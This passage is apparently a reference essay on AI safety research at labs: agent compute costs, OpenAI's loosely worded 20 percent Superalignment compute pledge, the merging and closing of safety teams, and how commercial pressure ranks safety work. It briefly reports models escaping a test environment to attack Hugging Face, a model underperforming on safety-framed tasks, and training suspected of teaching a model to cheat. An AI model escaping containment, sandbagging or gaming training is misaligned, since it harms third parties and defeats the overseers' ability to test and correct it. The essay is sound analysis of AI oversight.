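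In mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the October figure at $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The rise fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

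Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year, enough to pay another researcher at many companies. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than its list price, and the company also counts people who manage projects or build infrastructure as researchers. But agents are now a large expense, and they run on chips that customers and training runs also need. According to EconoTimes' reading of Anthropic's July figures, AI-driven R&D used twice as much compute as safety research, though the two categories may overlap.

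In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine AI agents an open problem in scalable oversight: how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a common forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they closed 97 percent of the performance gap after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week.

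Compute for the agents cost $22.50 an hour. If the two researchers each cost the company $500,000 a year, their week cost about $19,000, so the agents made much more progress for about the same money. The agents also ran for many more hours than the researchers worked, and the problem suited the agents because it had a score they could try to raise.

Newer models may save more of a researcher's time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a small randomized trial in which people had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that participants using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, a 1.8x speed-up. This task also had an obvious score, the script's running time.

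In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If they meant that the smaller team would get as much done, each remaining person would have to be about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, so respondents may have overstated how many people they would give up.

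Agents are much less reliable at some kinds of work than at others. In OpenAI's November figures, they succeeded at 79 percent of training-run checks but failed at about three quarters of complex coding tasks for inference. Researchers complained about agents' judgment and "AI slop." In September, high-level planning was still a tiny part of agents' output, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI has also found that one of its models did worse on some tasks when they were framed as safety research.

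Agents are therefore likely to help most with safety research that is already experimental and easy to score. Test design and safety cases, where people have to decide what would count as good evidence, will probably change more slowly. Transcript reading is somewhere in between, because a model can read every transcript and flag the unusual parts for a person to review.

Theory may change the most, because AI can now prove new mathematical results. On October 6, OpenAI published a set of results from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Theory groups once needed hardly any compute. With proofs arriving at that rate, they could be limited both by the compute needed to find and formalize proofs and by the number of people who can check them.

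The production function illustrates how agents make headcount-bound teams more vulnerable to chip shortages. Suppose a team of ten has a = 0.2 and its agents do as much work as another ten people. If the lab halves all the team's compute, including what the agents use, effective staff falls from 20 to 15 and output falls to 69 percent of its previous level. Without agents, the same cut would reduce output to 87 percent. If the agents did the work of 30 people, output would fall to 60 percent, almost as low as for a compute-bound team.

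Even after the cut, the team produces more with agents than ten people could alone. But it now depends more on compute, which can change in a week, than on staffing, which changes yearly. A lab can also more easily leave a position unfilled on the grounds that agents can cover the work, and then move the agents' chips to a use it considers better.

In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models improve themselves, the pace of progress depends almost entirely on available compute, and people mainly oversee and verify, according to Tom's Hardware's *anthropic says claude now writes more than 80 percent*. Nearly every safety agenda would then depend on compute, and a safety team's allowance of agents would matter more than its headcount. OpenAI's published median covers its whole research organization, so it doesn't show whether safety researchers get as much agent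 time as capability researchers.

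## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

In 2023 OpenAI expected that alignment research would soon depend mostly on compute, so it promised the work 20 percent of its own. This is the best-known compute pledge any lab has made. A compute pledge is a public promise to give a stated amount or share of compute to safety work. Ten months later OpenAI was closing the team that was supposed to lead the effort. People familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to 20 percent, while OpenAI said it was keeping its promise. The promise was worded loosely enough that both could be right.

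### The announcement

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on July 5, 2023, dealt with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which the company thought could arrive within the decade. OpenAI admitted that it had no way to control such a system. Its existing method relied on people judging a model's answers, and people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. The company gave itself until mid-2027, four years, to solve the core technical problems.

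In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort." Later in the announcement, it said it would use the 20 percent "over the next four years" for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment." It called the new team its main basic research bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a huge scale to work out how to align its smarter successors. They needed a way to train a model on tasks that people struggle to evaluate, for example by having other AI systems help the evaluators. They also needed automated searches for bad behavior and for warning signs inside the model.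 To test these searches, they would deliberately train some misaligned models and check that the searches caught them.

The team had about 20 people. Leike expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year and probably no more than 100 over the four years, because most of the growth would come from copies of the model. He summed up the strategy as "turn compute into alignment," a design in which compute would be the main limit on progress.

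Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, asked why OpenAI had chosen 20 percent rather than 5 or 80. Leike said the number had to be big enough to show the company was serious, but a much bigger one would have raised doubts about whether OpenAI could still train frontier models. He thought it plausible that the pledge exceeded all other investment in alignment combined. He also said the team still had a lot of work to do on how to spend the compute wisely, and might need much less of it or much more.

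Leike was confident about getting more compute. He told Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that a good plan for using extra chips would make a strong case for them. He said "I think we've mostly won, honestly" if solving the problem only required asking for more chips.

### What the team received

In December 2023 the team published its best-known result, from experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Leike had described the approach to Filan that summer. The researchers sorted the questions in existing datasets into those a small model could answer and those it couldn't, then looked for ways to make a large model more accurate on the whole set. The small model stands in for human supervisors, and the large one for a future system more capable than they are.

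About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn, for his Fortune investigation of May 21, 2024, that OpenAI never gave the team anything near 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. Leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though its total budget was far below that level. One of the sources said more ambitious projects stalled for lack of compute.

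The sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back vested equity from anyone who criticized it, though Altman said he hadn't known about that provision and that OpenAI had never used it. People close to a team tend to think it deserves more chips, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. But the sources agreed on a specific claim, that executives turned down requests from a team well under its promised share of compute, and they risked losing money by speaking.

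Leike made part of the same complaint under his own name. Sutskever announced his departure on May 14, and Leike announced his the next day. On May 17, Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities and had reached a breaking point. CNN (2024) quoted him as saying that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute," and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. Altman agreed that "we have a lot more to do."

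Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, most of the staff rebelled and Altman came back. A sixth said the team had been short of compute from the start. The first account suggests that the team lost compute because it lost Sutskever as its sponsor. If the sixth source is right, the pledge never had a real budget behind it, even when Sutskever, the chief scientist, was leading the team. Both accounts could be true if the shortage existed from the start and got worse after November.

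According to the business newsletter Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the Superalignment team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. The figure isn't an OpenAI disclosure, and it excludes any compute that other teams used for safety. It fits what Kahn's sources said, but it may come from some of the same people. If OpenAI measured the share in chip-hours, the team's share of actual computing power would be even smaller, because older chips are slower.

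### The closure

OpenAI has since closed other safety teams, but this closure bore most directly on a public promise. In Kahn's account, the breakup followed the two leaders' resignations, but OpenAI told CNN that it had begun dissolving the team "in recent weeks" and was moving the members into its other research groups, which would help it achieve its superalignment goals. If so, the breakup was probably under way before either leader announced his departure, and the resignations can't have caused it.

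There may also have been a scientific disagreement. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike with a post about the need for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would emphasize testing the models it was building much more than theoretical ways of making future ones safe. If OpenAI's leaders had come to doubt Superalignment's approach, they would have had a reason to cut it. But they could have said so when they turned down its requests, and they could have changed the pledge publicly.

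### What the pledge covered

On July 22, 2024, five senators wrote to Altman. Their first question was whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (US Senate, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not, what percentage it was giving.

The senators misquoted the pledge in two ways. They left out "secured to date," which made the promise sound much larger, and they replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general, which made it much easier to keep. They also asked OpenAI for the actual percentage only if it said it would not keep the pledge.

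OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on July 31 that the company was upholding its commitment, which "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company." He restored the limit to compute OpenAI "had secured," which the senators had left out, but kept their broader description of what the compute was for. The next day Altman posted that OpenAI would give at least 20 percent of "the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company," as NDTV (2024) quoted him, without mentioning 2023. Neither gave a figure for the compute used so far.

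OpenAI has a point that it did not promise the compute to the Superalignment team alone. It had written from the start that many teams would contribute, and Leike told Wiblin in July 2023 that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team." He said another group with more experience of large training runs might use a lot of the compute to scale up a method that Superalignment had invented. Most people overlooked this, including Wiblin, who introduced the interview by describing the pledge as over 20 percent of OpenAI's computational resources for the Superalignment project.

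In the original text, OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, which doesn't fit the wider claim that the pledge covered safety work in general. OpenAI described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models, misuse and bias. Leike made the same distinction, telling Filan that aligning current products had become a project of more than a hundred people across many teams, while his own team worked on problems that didn't exist yet. If the product work counts toward the 20 percent, OpenAI could have met much of its pledge by continuing its existing work.

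### The arithmetic

To keep its promise, OpenAI would have had to decide how to spread the compute over four years. One of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Let S be the compute OpenAI had secured in July 2023. A fifth of S, spread evenly over four years, is 0.05 × S a year. If OpenAI's fleet of chips starts at S and grows by a factor of g each year, the pledge's share of the fleet in year n is

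0.05 / g^(n−1)

The power capacity of OpenAI's data centers roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025, so the table uses g = 3. The last column assumes that "secured" included chips on order, and that these made S three times as large as the fleet running at the time.

| Year of the pledge | Size of fleet (first year = 1) | 5% of S a year | 20% of S a year | 5% of S a year, with orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
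| 1 | 1 | 5% | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5% |
| 3 | 9 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 27 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| All four years | 40 | 0.5% | 2% | 1.5% |

On the weakest reading, OpenAI promised half a percent of the compute it would use over the four years. Newer chips do more work per watt, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, the promised share on this reading would fall faster, to less than 0.1 percent of OpenAI's computing power in the final year.

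Leike told both interviewers that "secured" meant the chips OpenAI had plus everything it had put in purchase orders for. Counting orders makes the pledge larger, by an amount that depends on how much OpenAI had ordered. The pledge would amount to 20 percent of all the compute OpenAI would use through mid-2027 only if the company had already ordered all of it, which it probably hadn't. OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 17 times what it had been two years earlier, and Epoch AI notes that the company signed up Google as a supplier in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Much of today's fleet therefore comes from contracts made after the pledge.

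Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, a rough value for S. Five percent of that is 5,000 H100s running all year, worth about $130 million at $3 an hour. This would have been generous for a small group, with 200 chips for each of the 25 people on the team when it closed. One or two percent would be 1,000 to 2,000 chips, or 40 to 80 per person. That is still plenty for experiments on small models, but not enough to repeatedly train models near the frontier, which the plan was moving toward.

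If the New Yorker's percentage refers to roughly the same stock of compute, the team received 20 to 40 percent of what it was due under the least demanding even schedule. Under the production function from the previous section, a strongly compute-bound team (a = 0.8) with 30 percent of its compute produces about 38 percent of what it would produce with all of it.

The 1 to 2 percent also matches the most back-loaded of the three schedules that Kahn's source listed. OpenAI could say that it always planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, which runs until July 2027. Such a schedule would be defensible, because a team of 20 that was still working out how to use the compute couldn't have used a fifth of it well in the first year, and the automated researcher that was meant to use most of it didn't exist. Later compute would also go to experiments on better models. But this doesn't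 explain why executives refused requests from a team that did have experiments to run, or why they broke up the team before most of the compute was due.

Waiting also makes the promise much easier to keep. On the weakest reading, the whole obligation is 5,000 H100s for four years, which OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have delivered in just over four days. If the promise meant 20 percent a year, it would have taken about 17 days. Because the amount promised is fixed in 2023 chips, a lab whose fleet triples every year always has a reason to postpone delivering it.

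It is therefore hard to show that OpenAI broke its literal promise, but the promise clearly didn't protect the research. Anthropic made no comparable pledge, yet safety research used very roughly 4.4 percent of all its compute in one week of July 2026. In the same month, OpenAI's pledge would have required between 0.2 and 0.7 percent of OpenAI's compute, if the pledge didn't cover compute on order. OpenAI may well spend far more than that on safety, but the pledge doesn't oblige it to.

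### What a binding pledge needs to specify

A pledge can bind a lab only if outsiders can tell when the lab has broken it. OpenAI's pledge did not specify what the 20 percent was a share of, when the compute would be provided, who was entitled to it, how anyone would check, or what would happen if it wasn't provided.

A lab can promise safety research a share of a fixed amount of compute or a share of whatever compute it has at the time. A fixed amount is easier to verify, but it matters less as the lab's total compute grows. The lab should state that amount in H100 equivalents and say whether it includes chips on order. A share of current R&D compute keeps pace with growth, but the lab has to publish its total, which most labs keep secret. Either way, the lab has to define which work qualifies. Within 13 months, OpenAI broadened its definition from superintelligence alignment to safety in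 general without acknowledging the change.

A quarterly schedule would have settled the argument over whether the promise meant 5 or 20 percent a year, and would have matched how OpenAI already budgeted compute. A lab could start at 2 percent and rise to 10 as the team learned to use the chips, provided it published the steps in advance. Unspent compute should carry over as a share of the fleet rather than a number of chips, or the lab would still gain by waiting.

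The owner of the compute is the person who can use it without asking permission. Leike and Sutskever were responsible for the research, but McGrew and Murati helped decide whether it got extra chips. And because OpenAI had promised the compute for work on a problem, not to a particular team, no one was clearly entitled to claim it once the team was gone. A better pledge would name an owner and a successor, and let the owner return chips the team can't use, so that no one has to run pointless experiments to use them up.

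Reporting would mean publishing the compute delivered each quarter, adjusted for the age of the chips, alongside the compute requested and refused. One table of these figures could have shown roughly what Kahn learned from half a dozen people willing to risk their equity. OpenAI could also have used the figures to rebut its critics if they were wrong.

The remedy for a shortfall is the hardest part, because a lab has little reason to write a penalty against itself. A modest version would require executives to explain any shortfall to the board and the public within a set time, and to make it up before the next large training run. Proposals for minimum safety shares go further and involve outside auditors. OpenAI's pledge had no remedy. Leike resigned, and the senators wrote to the company, which told them that the commitment still stood.

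## What changes when a safety team is merged, split or closed

When OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, it moved the remaining researchers to other teams instead of laying them off, and it has handled most of its later safety reorganizations the same way. A company that does this can truthfully say that it hasn't cut its safety staff. But the researchers get new managers with other priorities, and some of their projects end up with nobody in charge.

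### OpenAI's reorganizations

Most of the teams involved date from late 2023. After its head of trust and safety stepped down that July, OpenAI gave up looking for a replacement and divided the work among three teams, according to a report by The Information summarized in Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems handled the safe release of models, Superalignment worked on future AI smarter than people, and Preparedness assessed whether models were dangerous.

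A fourth team, AGI Readiness, advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and said limits on what he could publish were one reason he left, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its members to other departments.

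Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on September 25, 2024, the same day that Murati said she was leaving, and put Joshua Achiam in charge. By February 2026 OpenAI had dissolved it, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist," as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported. Achiam resigned that July. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. That is closer to what AGI Readiness did than to Superalignment's work, though some press accounts call the team Superalignment's successor. Mission Alignment's closure is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's support for technical alignment research.

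The biggest change came in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, who had run OpenAI's Safety Systems since 2024, announced he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, merged safety with research and put both under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* notes that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead once before in the previous two years.

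OpenAI's Preparedness team has had three heads, and none of them lasted a full year. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the first, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the job about eight months later to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI announced neither change. It hired a third head, Dylan Scandinaro, early in 2026, but he no longer held the post by mid-August. Someone who runs a team for eight months goes through two or three quarterly compute budgets and perhaps one round of hiring approvals, which isn't long enough to establish a multi-year project.

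### The dispute over Preparedness

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave the team's duties to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological risk and for hacking. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

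OpenAI denied the report on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for repeating the claim. Constantin left the original article up under a note with OpenAI's denial and an admission that The Next Web should have sought comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

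The two accounts agree that different people now lead the work on different risks and that the work continues. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job, although Engadget described the change as "staff cuts" in the part of its article that predates the correction. Engadget understood that Scandinaro was no longer head of Preparedness, and OpenAI's statement mentioned no successor.

The Financial Times and Engadget disagree about whether OpenAI's Preparedness team still exists. If the Financial Times is right, the team's members now belong to other groups. If Engadget is right that losing Scandinaro was the only change, they still work together but have no overall head below Jain. OpenAI could settle this by publishing who is on the team and who sets its budget.

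Two other statements by the company make its denial harder to interpret. In April 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was spread across multiple teams, so there may have been less to disband in 2026 than the headlines implied, although hiring Scandinaro suggests that OpenAI had since reunited at least some of that work. Brockman defended the 2026 restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development," in remarks that Calcalistech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* took from the Financial Times. That would be a strange way to describe removing one manager, though he may have meant the wider merger of safety and research.

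Losing a leader whose only job was Preparedness probably matters more to the research than whether "disbanded" is the right word. Jain can ask for chips and positions for Preparedness, but she also has to ask for them for the rest of her department.

### Chips, hires and reporting lines

After a merger, a safety team's lead submits requests for chips and staff to a new manager instead of to an executive who decides between teams. The manager combines them into a larger request and can trim them before any executive sees them. The manager also inherits the team's unfilled positions and can use them to hire for something else.

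Splitting a safety team can end a project even if the lab cuts no staff or chips. Suppose a lab divides the fictional team from earlier in this reference, which had twelve people and 1,200 chips, evenly among three product groups. Each group gets four people and 400 chips, so no group can run a 1,200-chip experiment alone. The three managers would have to pool their chips for work that none of them had planned.

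Reorganizations also change how many managers a safety concern must pass through to reach the chief executive. In spring 2026 Altman told staff that he would stop overseeing safety and security directly to concentrate on raising money and building data centers. Safety went to Chen and security to Brockman, according to reporting by The Information cited in Intelligibberish's blog post *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*. In July, Chen put Glaese between himself and the safety teams. Assuming Chen reports to Altman, the head of safety went from one step below the chief executive to three within a few months, and the biological risk lead is now four steps below him. Managers at each step can drop or soften a concern, but the layers exist so that they can also resolve it sensibly without involving the person above.

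Glaese's role also changes how disagreements between research and safety are settled. When the two have separate heads, a serious disagreement over chips or a launch date has to go to someone more senior, who hears both sides. A single head of both can decide alone. This is quicker, and the decision may be just as good, but more senior leaders may never learn that there was a disagreement.

### Who can object to a release

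At OpenAI, committees have most of the formal responsibility for reviewing releases, so closing a safety team doesn't remove it. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough and advises the company's leaders. The board has its own Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Altman was an original member but had left by September 2024.

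In early 2025 OpenAI put what its spokesperson called "all governance" of safety under the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group, whose chairs served one-year terms meant to combine experience with fresh perspectives. This gives the group some independence from any particular team, though OpenAI didn't publish its members' names.

But both committees depend on evidence that other people produce. If the staff who test a model work under the executive who wants to release it, they have a reason to describe a borderline result generously, or to finish the report so late that delaying the release looks unreasonable. They might do neither, but the committee would find it hard to tell whether they had.

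A team lead can also object to a launch informally, for instance by refusing to sign off on a test report or by telling a colleague in product that the launch is a mistake. The influence of such an objection depends on the lead's standing, and a successor starts with less standing.

### Who sees the whole picture

Constantin concluded that after the July changes "no single team now holds the whole picture" at OpenAI. Dividing preparedness by subject makes sense for most of the work, since biological and hacking risks need different tests, but it can miss dangerous combinations of abilities. If the cybersecurity lead found a model fairly good at breaking into systems, and the self-improvement lead found that it could work alone for days, each result might be acceptable by itself. But a model with both abilities could keep attacking a network until it got in. Somebody has to be responsible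 for considering the two findings together.

At OpenAI that is now presumably Jain, along with the Safety Advisory Group. Jain also took over the rest of Heidecke's department, which covered dangerous-capability tests, alignment training and the reward rules used in that training. Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and Scandinaro might have helped, but the first three left the company or announced that they were leaving in July 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* and other outlets reported, and Scandinaro lost the Preparedness post at about the same time.

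This problem also existed when OpenAI had more separate teams. In 2025 a former employee, describing that period, told Obsolete that the company's safety procedures were "very siloed" and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised."

### Projects with no new owner

Brundage wrote in his farewell post that the economic research group, which until recently had been part of his AGI Readiness team, would move under OpenAI's new chief economist. He was also working with Achiam to transfer some of the team's other projects to Mission Alignment.

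The economists' work went to someone whose own job was economic research. The projects that went to Mission Alignment had to move again 16 months later, when OpenAI closed that team too. The company said the team's work would continue throughout the organization. Some of it may have, but no particular person was responsible for it any longer, and people outside OpenAI can't easily check whether it continued.

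OpenAI's alignment research changed leaders twice within three months after Superalignment closed. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, took over the work after Leike left in May 2024, but by August he had gone to Anthropic. Researchers whose projects had survived the first change then had to explain them to a second new leader.

Some researchers leave instead of joining another team. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes a former researcher's estimate that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety at the company were still there by August 2024. They left for various reasons, and the estimate came from someone who had quit over safety, but OpenAI couldn't count on keeping people just by offering them a place on another team.

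### Other companies

In March 2023 the journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported that Microsoft had laid off the last seven members of its ethics and society team, which had about 30 people in 2020. Microsoft had moved most of the team elsewhere in October 2022, when an executive told the team that it was "evolving" and that more of the effort would go into individual product teams. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, and in 2024 it reported that more than 400 people across the company worked on responsible AI, up from about 350 the year before. But former members of the closed team objected to the loss of its role, which they said had been to turn the office's general principles into rules that product designers could use.

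Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The Information and Reuters reported that most members would join the group building generative AI products and the rest would work on AI infrastructure. Meta said the team's members would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company.

Google moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind in April 2024. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said this would bring them closer to where Google builds its models, the same reason Chen gave two years later. A line of research can also end for scientific reasons, without any reorganization. In 2025 DeepMind's interpretability researchers chose to make sparse autoencoders a lower priority after getting disappointing results, which they published.

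CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of xAI's already small safety staff had announced they were leaving. Around the same time, users were getting xAI's Grok model to produce sexualized images of real people who had not consented. It isn't clear whether the departures were related to this.

In March 2026, Anthropic instead combined three teams into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, under cofounder Jack Clark. One of them, the Frontier Red Team, tests models for dangerous abilities, and the other two study AI's effects on society and the economy. Some of this work is similar to what OpenAI had given to AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. A merger under a founder can raise a team's standing, but it is too soon to know whether this one will last.

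### The case for embedding safety staff

Chen told employees that safety work should be part of developing frontier models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He also told Wired, as Gizmodo reported, that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before."

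The argument for merging a safety team into the training team is reasonable, because a model is easiest to fix before its training has finished. A safety team that first sees a model a week before launch can approve it, recommend a delay or ask for another filter. A researcher working with the training team can suggest removing a faulty training exercise, like the ones Anthropic suspected of teaching its model to cheat. A separate safety team without access to the exercises could describe the bad behavior but not fix its cause.

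Separate teams also risk being ignored. They can publish good papers and write alarming memos while the people building the product carry on as before. A researcher who eats lunch with the training team and has fixed a few of its bugs has a better chance of being heard.

### The case for a separate team

According to The Next Web, critics say that a safety team inside a research organization has less structural independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. A safety researcher who reports to the head of research depends on that person for promotion, chips and pay, and objecting to a launch means objecting to that person's main project.

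AI Datum Point's critical newsletter post *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* argues that this structure matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left. It singles out Chen's sentence about faster training and shorter release cycles, which Chen gave as a reason for integration. But the faster pace also makes it harder for embedded staff to do anything except help with the next launch.

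Release work can quickly reduce the time an embedded researcher has for long-term research. Suppose each release takes six weeks of the researcher's time, and long-term research gets whatever is left of the year.

| Releases a year | Weeks on releases | Weeks left for long-term research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12 | 40 |
| 4 | 24 | 28 |
| 6 | 36 | 16 |
| 8 | 48 | 4 |

Going from four releases a year to eight cuts the time for long-term research by 86 percent, even though nobody has decided that the research matters less. A separate team would protect researchers from this if its managers refused to lend them out for launches.

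Banks faced a similar choice between independence and integration, and ended up with both. Under the Basel standards, a bank that uses its own models to measure trading risk must have a risk control unit that is independent of the traders and reports directly to senior management. The bank must also use those measurements in its daily management of risk. An AI lab following this approach would put the people who fix models inside the training teams and keep the people who test them under separate management. OpenAI's board committee provides some of that independence, but the people who test the models now report, through Jain and Glaese, to the chief research officer.

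Long-term research fits neither role well, because a team studying how to supervise AI that doesn't exist yet has no product to fix and no launch to judge. It needs a budget that lasts for several years, and a separate team doesn't guarantee one. OpenAI closed Superalignment, a separate team, within a year. A separate team may even be easier to end, since an executive can do it with one decision. But the comparison with embedded research is skewed, because journalists notice when a named team closes and seldom hear when two embedded researchers give up a long-term project.

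### Evidence from what happened next

No lab publishes the best evidence of what a reorganization changes, which would be a before-and-after comparison of the same work, with details such as the chips it received, the launches it delayed and the projects it finished. After Heidecke's exit, Gizmodo noted that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was weakening safety procedures to release products faster, and acknowledged that a young industry may just not have worked out where safety checks belong. The few known outcomes don't all favor the same team design.

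In April 2025, around the time an OpenAI spokesperson described preparedness work as spread across several teams, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The spokesperson said that the company's safety practices were still rigorous and that claims of reduced testing weren't very fair. Critics of dispersed teams would predict weaker testing, but OpenAI was also under heavy pressure from competitors, which would have affected a separate team as well.

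The attack on Hugging Face is awkward for the critics because OpenAI's older, more separate structure failed to get a warning acted on. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives about weak security around model testing, according to a New York Times investigation that ran in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI had not yet merged safety with research at that point. It had a head of safety systems and, for at least some of that time, a head of Preparedness, a post that was still filled in July according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. OpenAI now says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

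In the weeks after the merger, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking skills and paused some training. These costly steps are evidence that an integrated organization can still stop its own work. However, OpenAI would probably have paused after a public disaster under any structure. Stronger evidence would be a launch that OpenAI delayed because its safety staff warned against it, before anything had gone wrong.

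Then in October David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's big launches, resigned. His work was about as close to the release process as safety work gets. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company's trial-and-error approach to releasing models "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures," and that these failures were growing in scale as the systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays these passages from TechCrunch's report. He was criticizing how OpenAI makes release decisions, and moving safety staff closer to those decisions wouldn't by itself change that.

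When Microsoft's ethics and society team was down to seven people, it wrote a memo warning that Bing's image generator could harm artists by imitating their styles, and suggested safeguards. Employees told Schiffer and Newton that Microsoft launched a test version without adopting the suggestions. The company said it had changed the tool to address the concerns. In either account, a central team found the problem and the product group decided what to do about it.

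OpenAI's own teams provide one more comparison, which is how each fared when it lost its leader.

| Team | What product launches needed from it | When its leader left or changed jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superalignment | Very little | OpenAI closed it the same week |
| AGI Readiness | Very little | OpenAI broke it up |
| Mission Alignment | Very little | OpenAI closed it and gave its leader a new title |
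| Preparedness | Tests for dangerous abilities | Kept its name through two changes of head, with its fate disputed after the third |
| Safety Systems | Safeguards and alignment training | Continued under new heads in 2024 and 2026 |

Only the teams that OpenAI needed to ship products outlasted their leaders. Five teams at one company are too few to establish a rule, and the causes differ. OpenAI says it had begun to dissolve Superalignment before the team's leaders resigned. Mission Alignment, with seven people, was small enough to close easily, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Superalignment was more than three times as big.

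## How commercial priorities decide which safety work continues

A shortage of chips may help explain why the safety teams that OpenAI needed for its launches did better than Superalignment. A lab short of chips has to weigh each safety project against other uses for them, and projects that bring benefits soon do best in that comparison. These include safety work that protects revenue, prevents an embarrassing incident or helps a model launch on time. Research on supervising AI far more capable than today's may matter more in the end, but its benefits are years away and hard to demonstrate, so it can lose out every quarter even if every executive involved thinks it is important.

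### How delay changes the ranking

Suppose a lab gives each project the score

p × V × d^T

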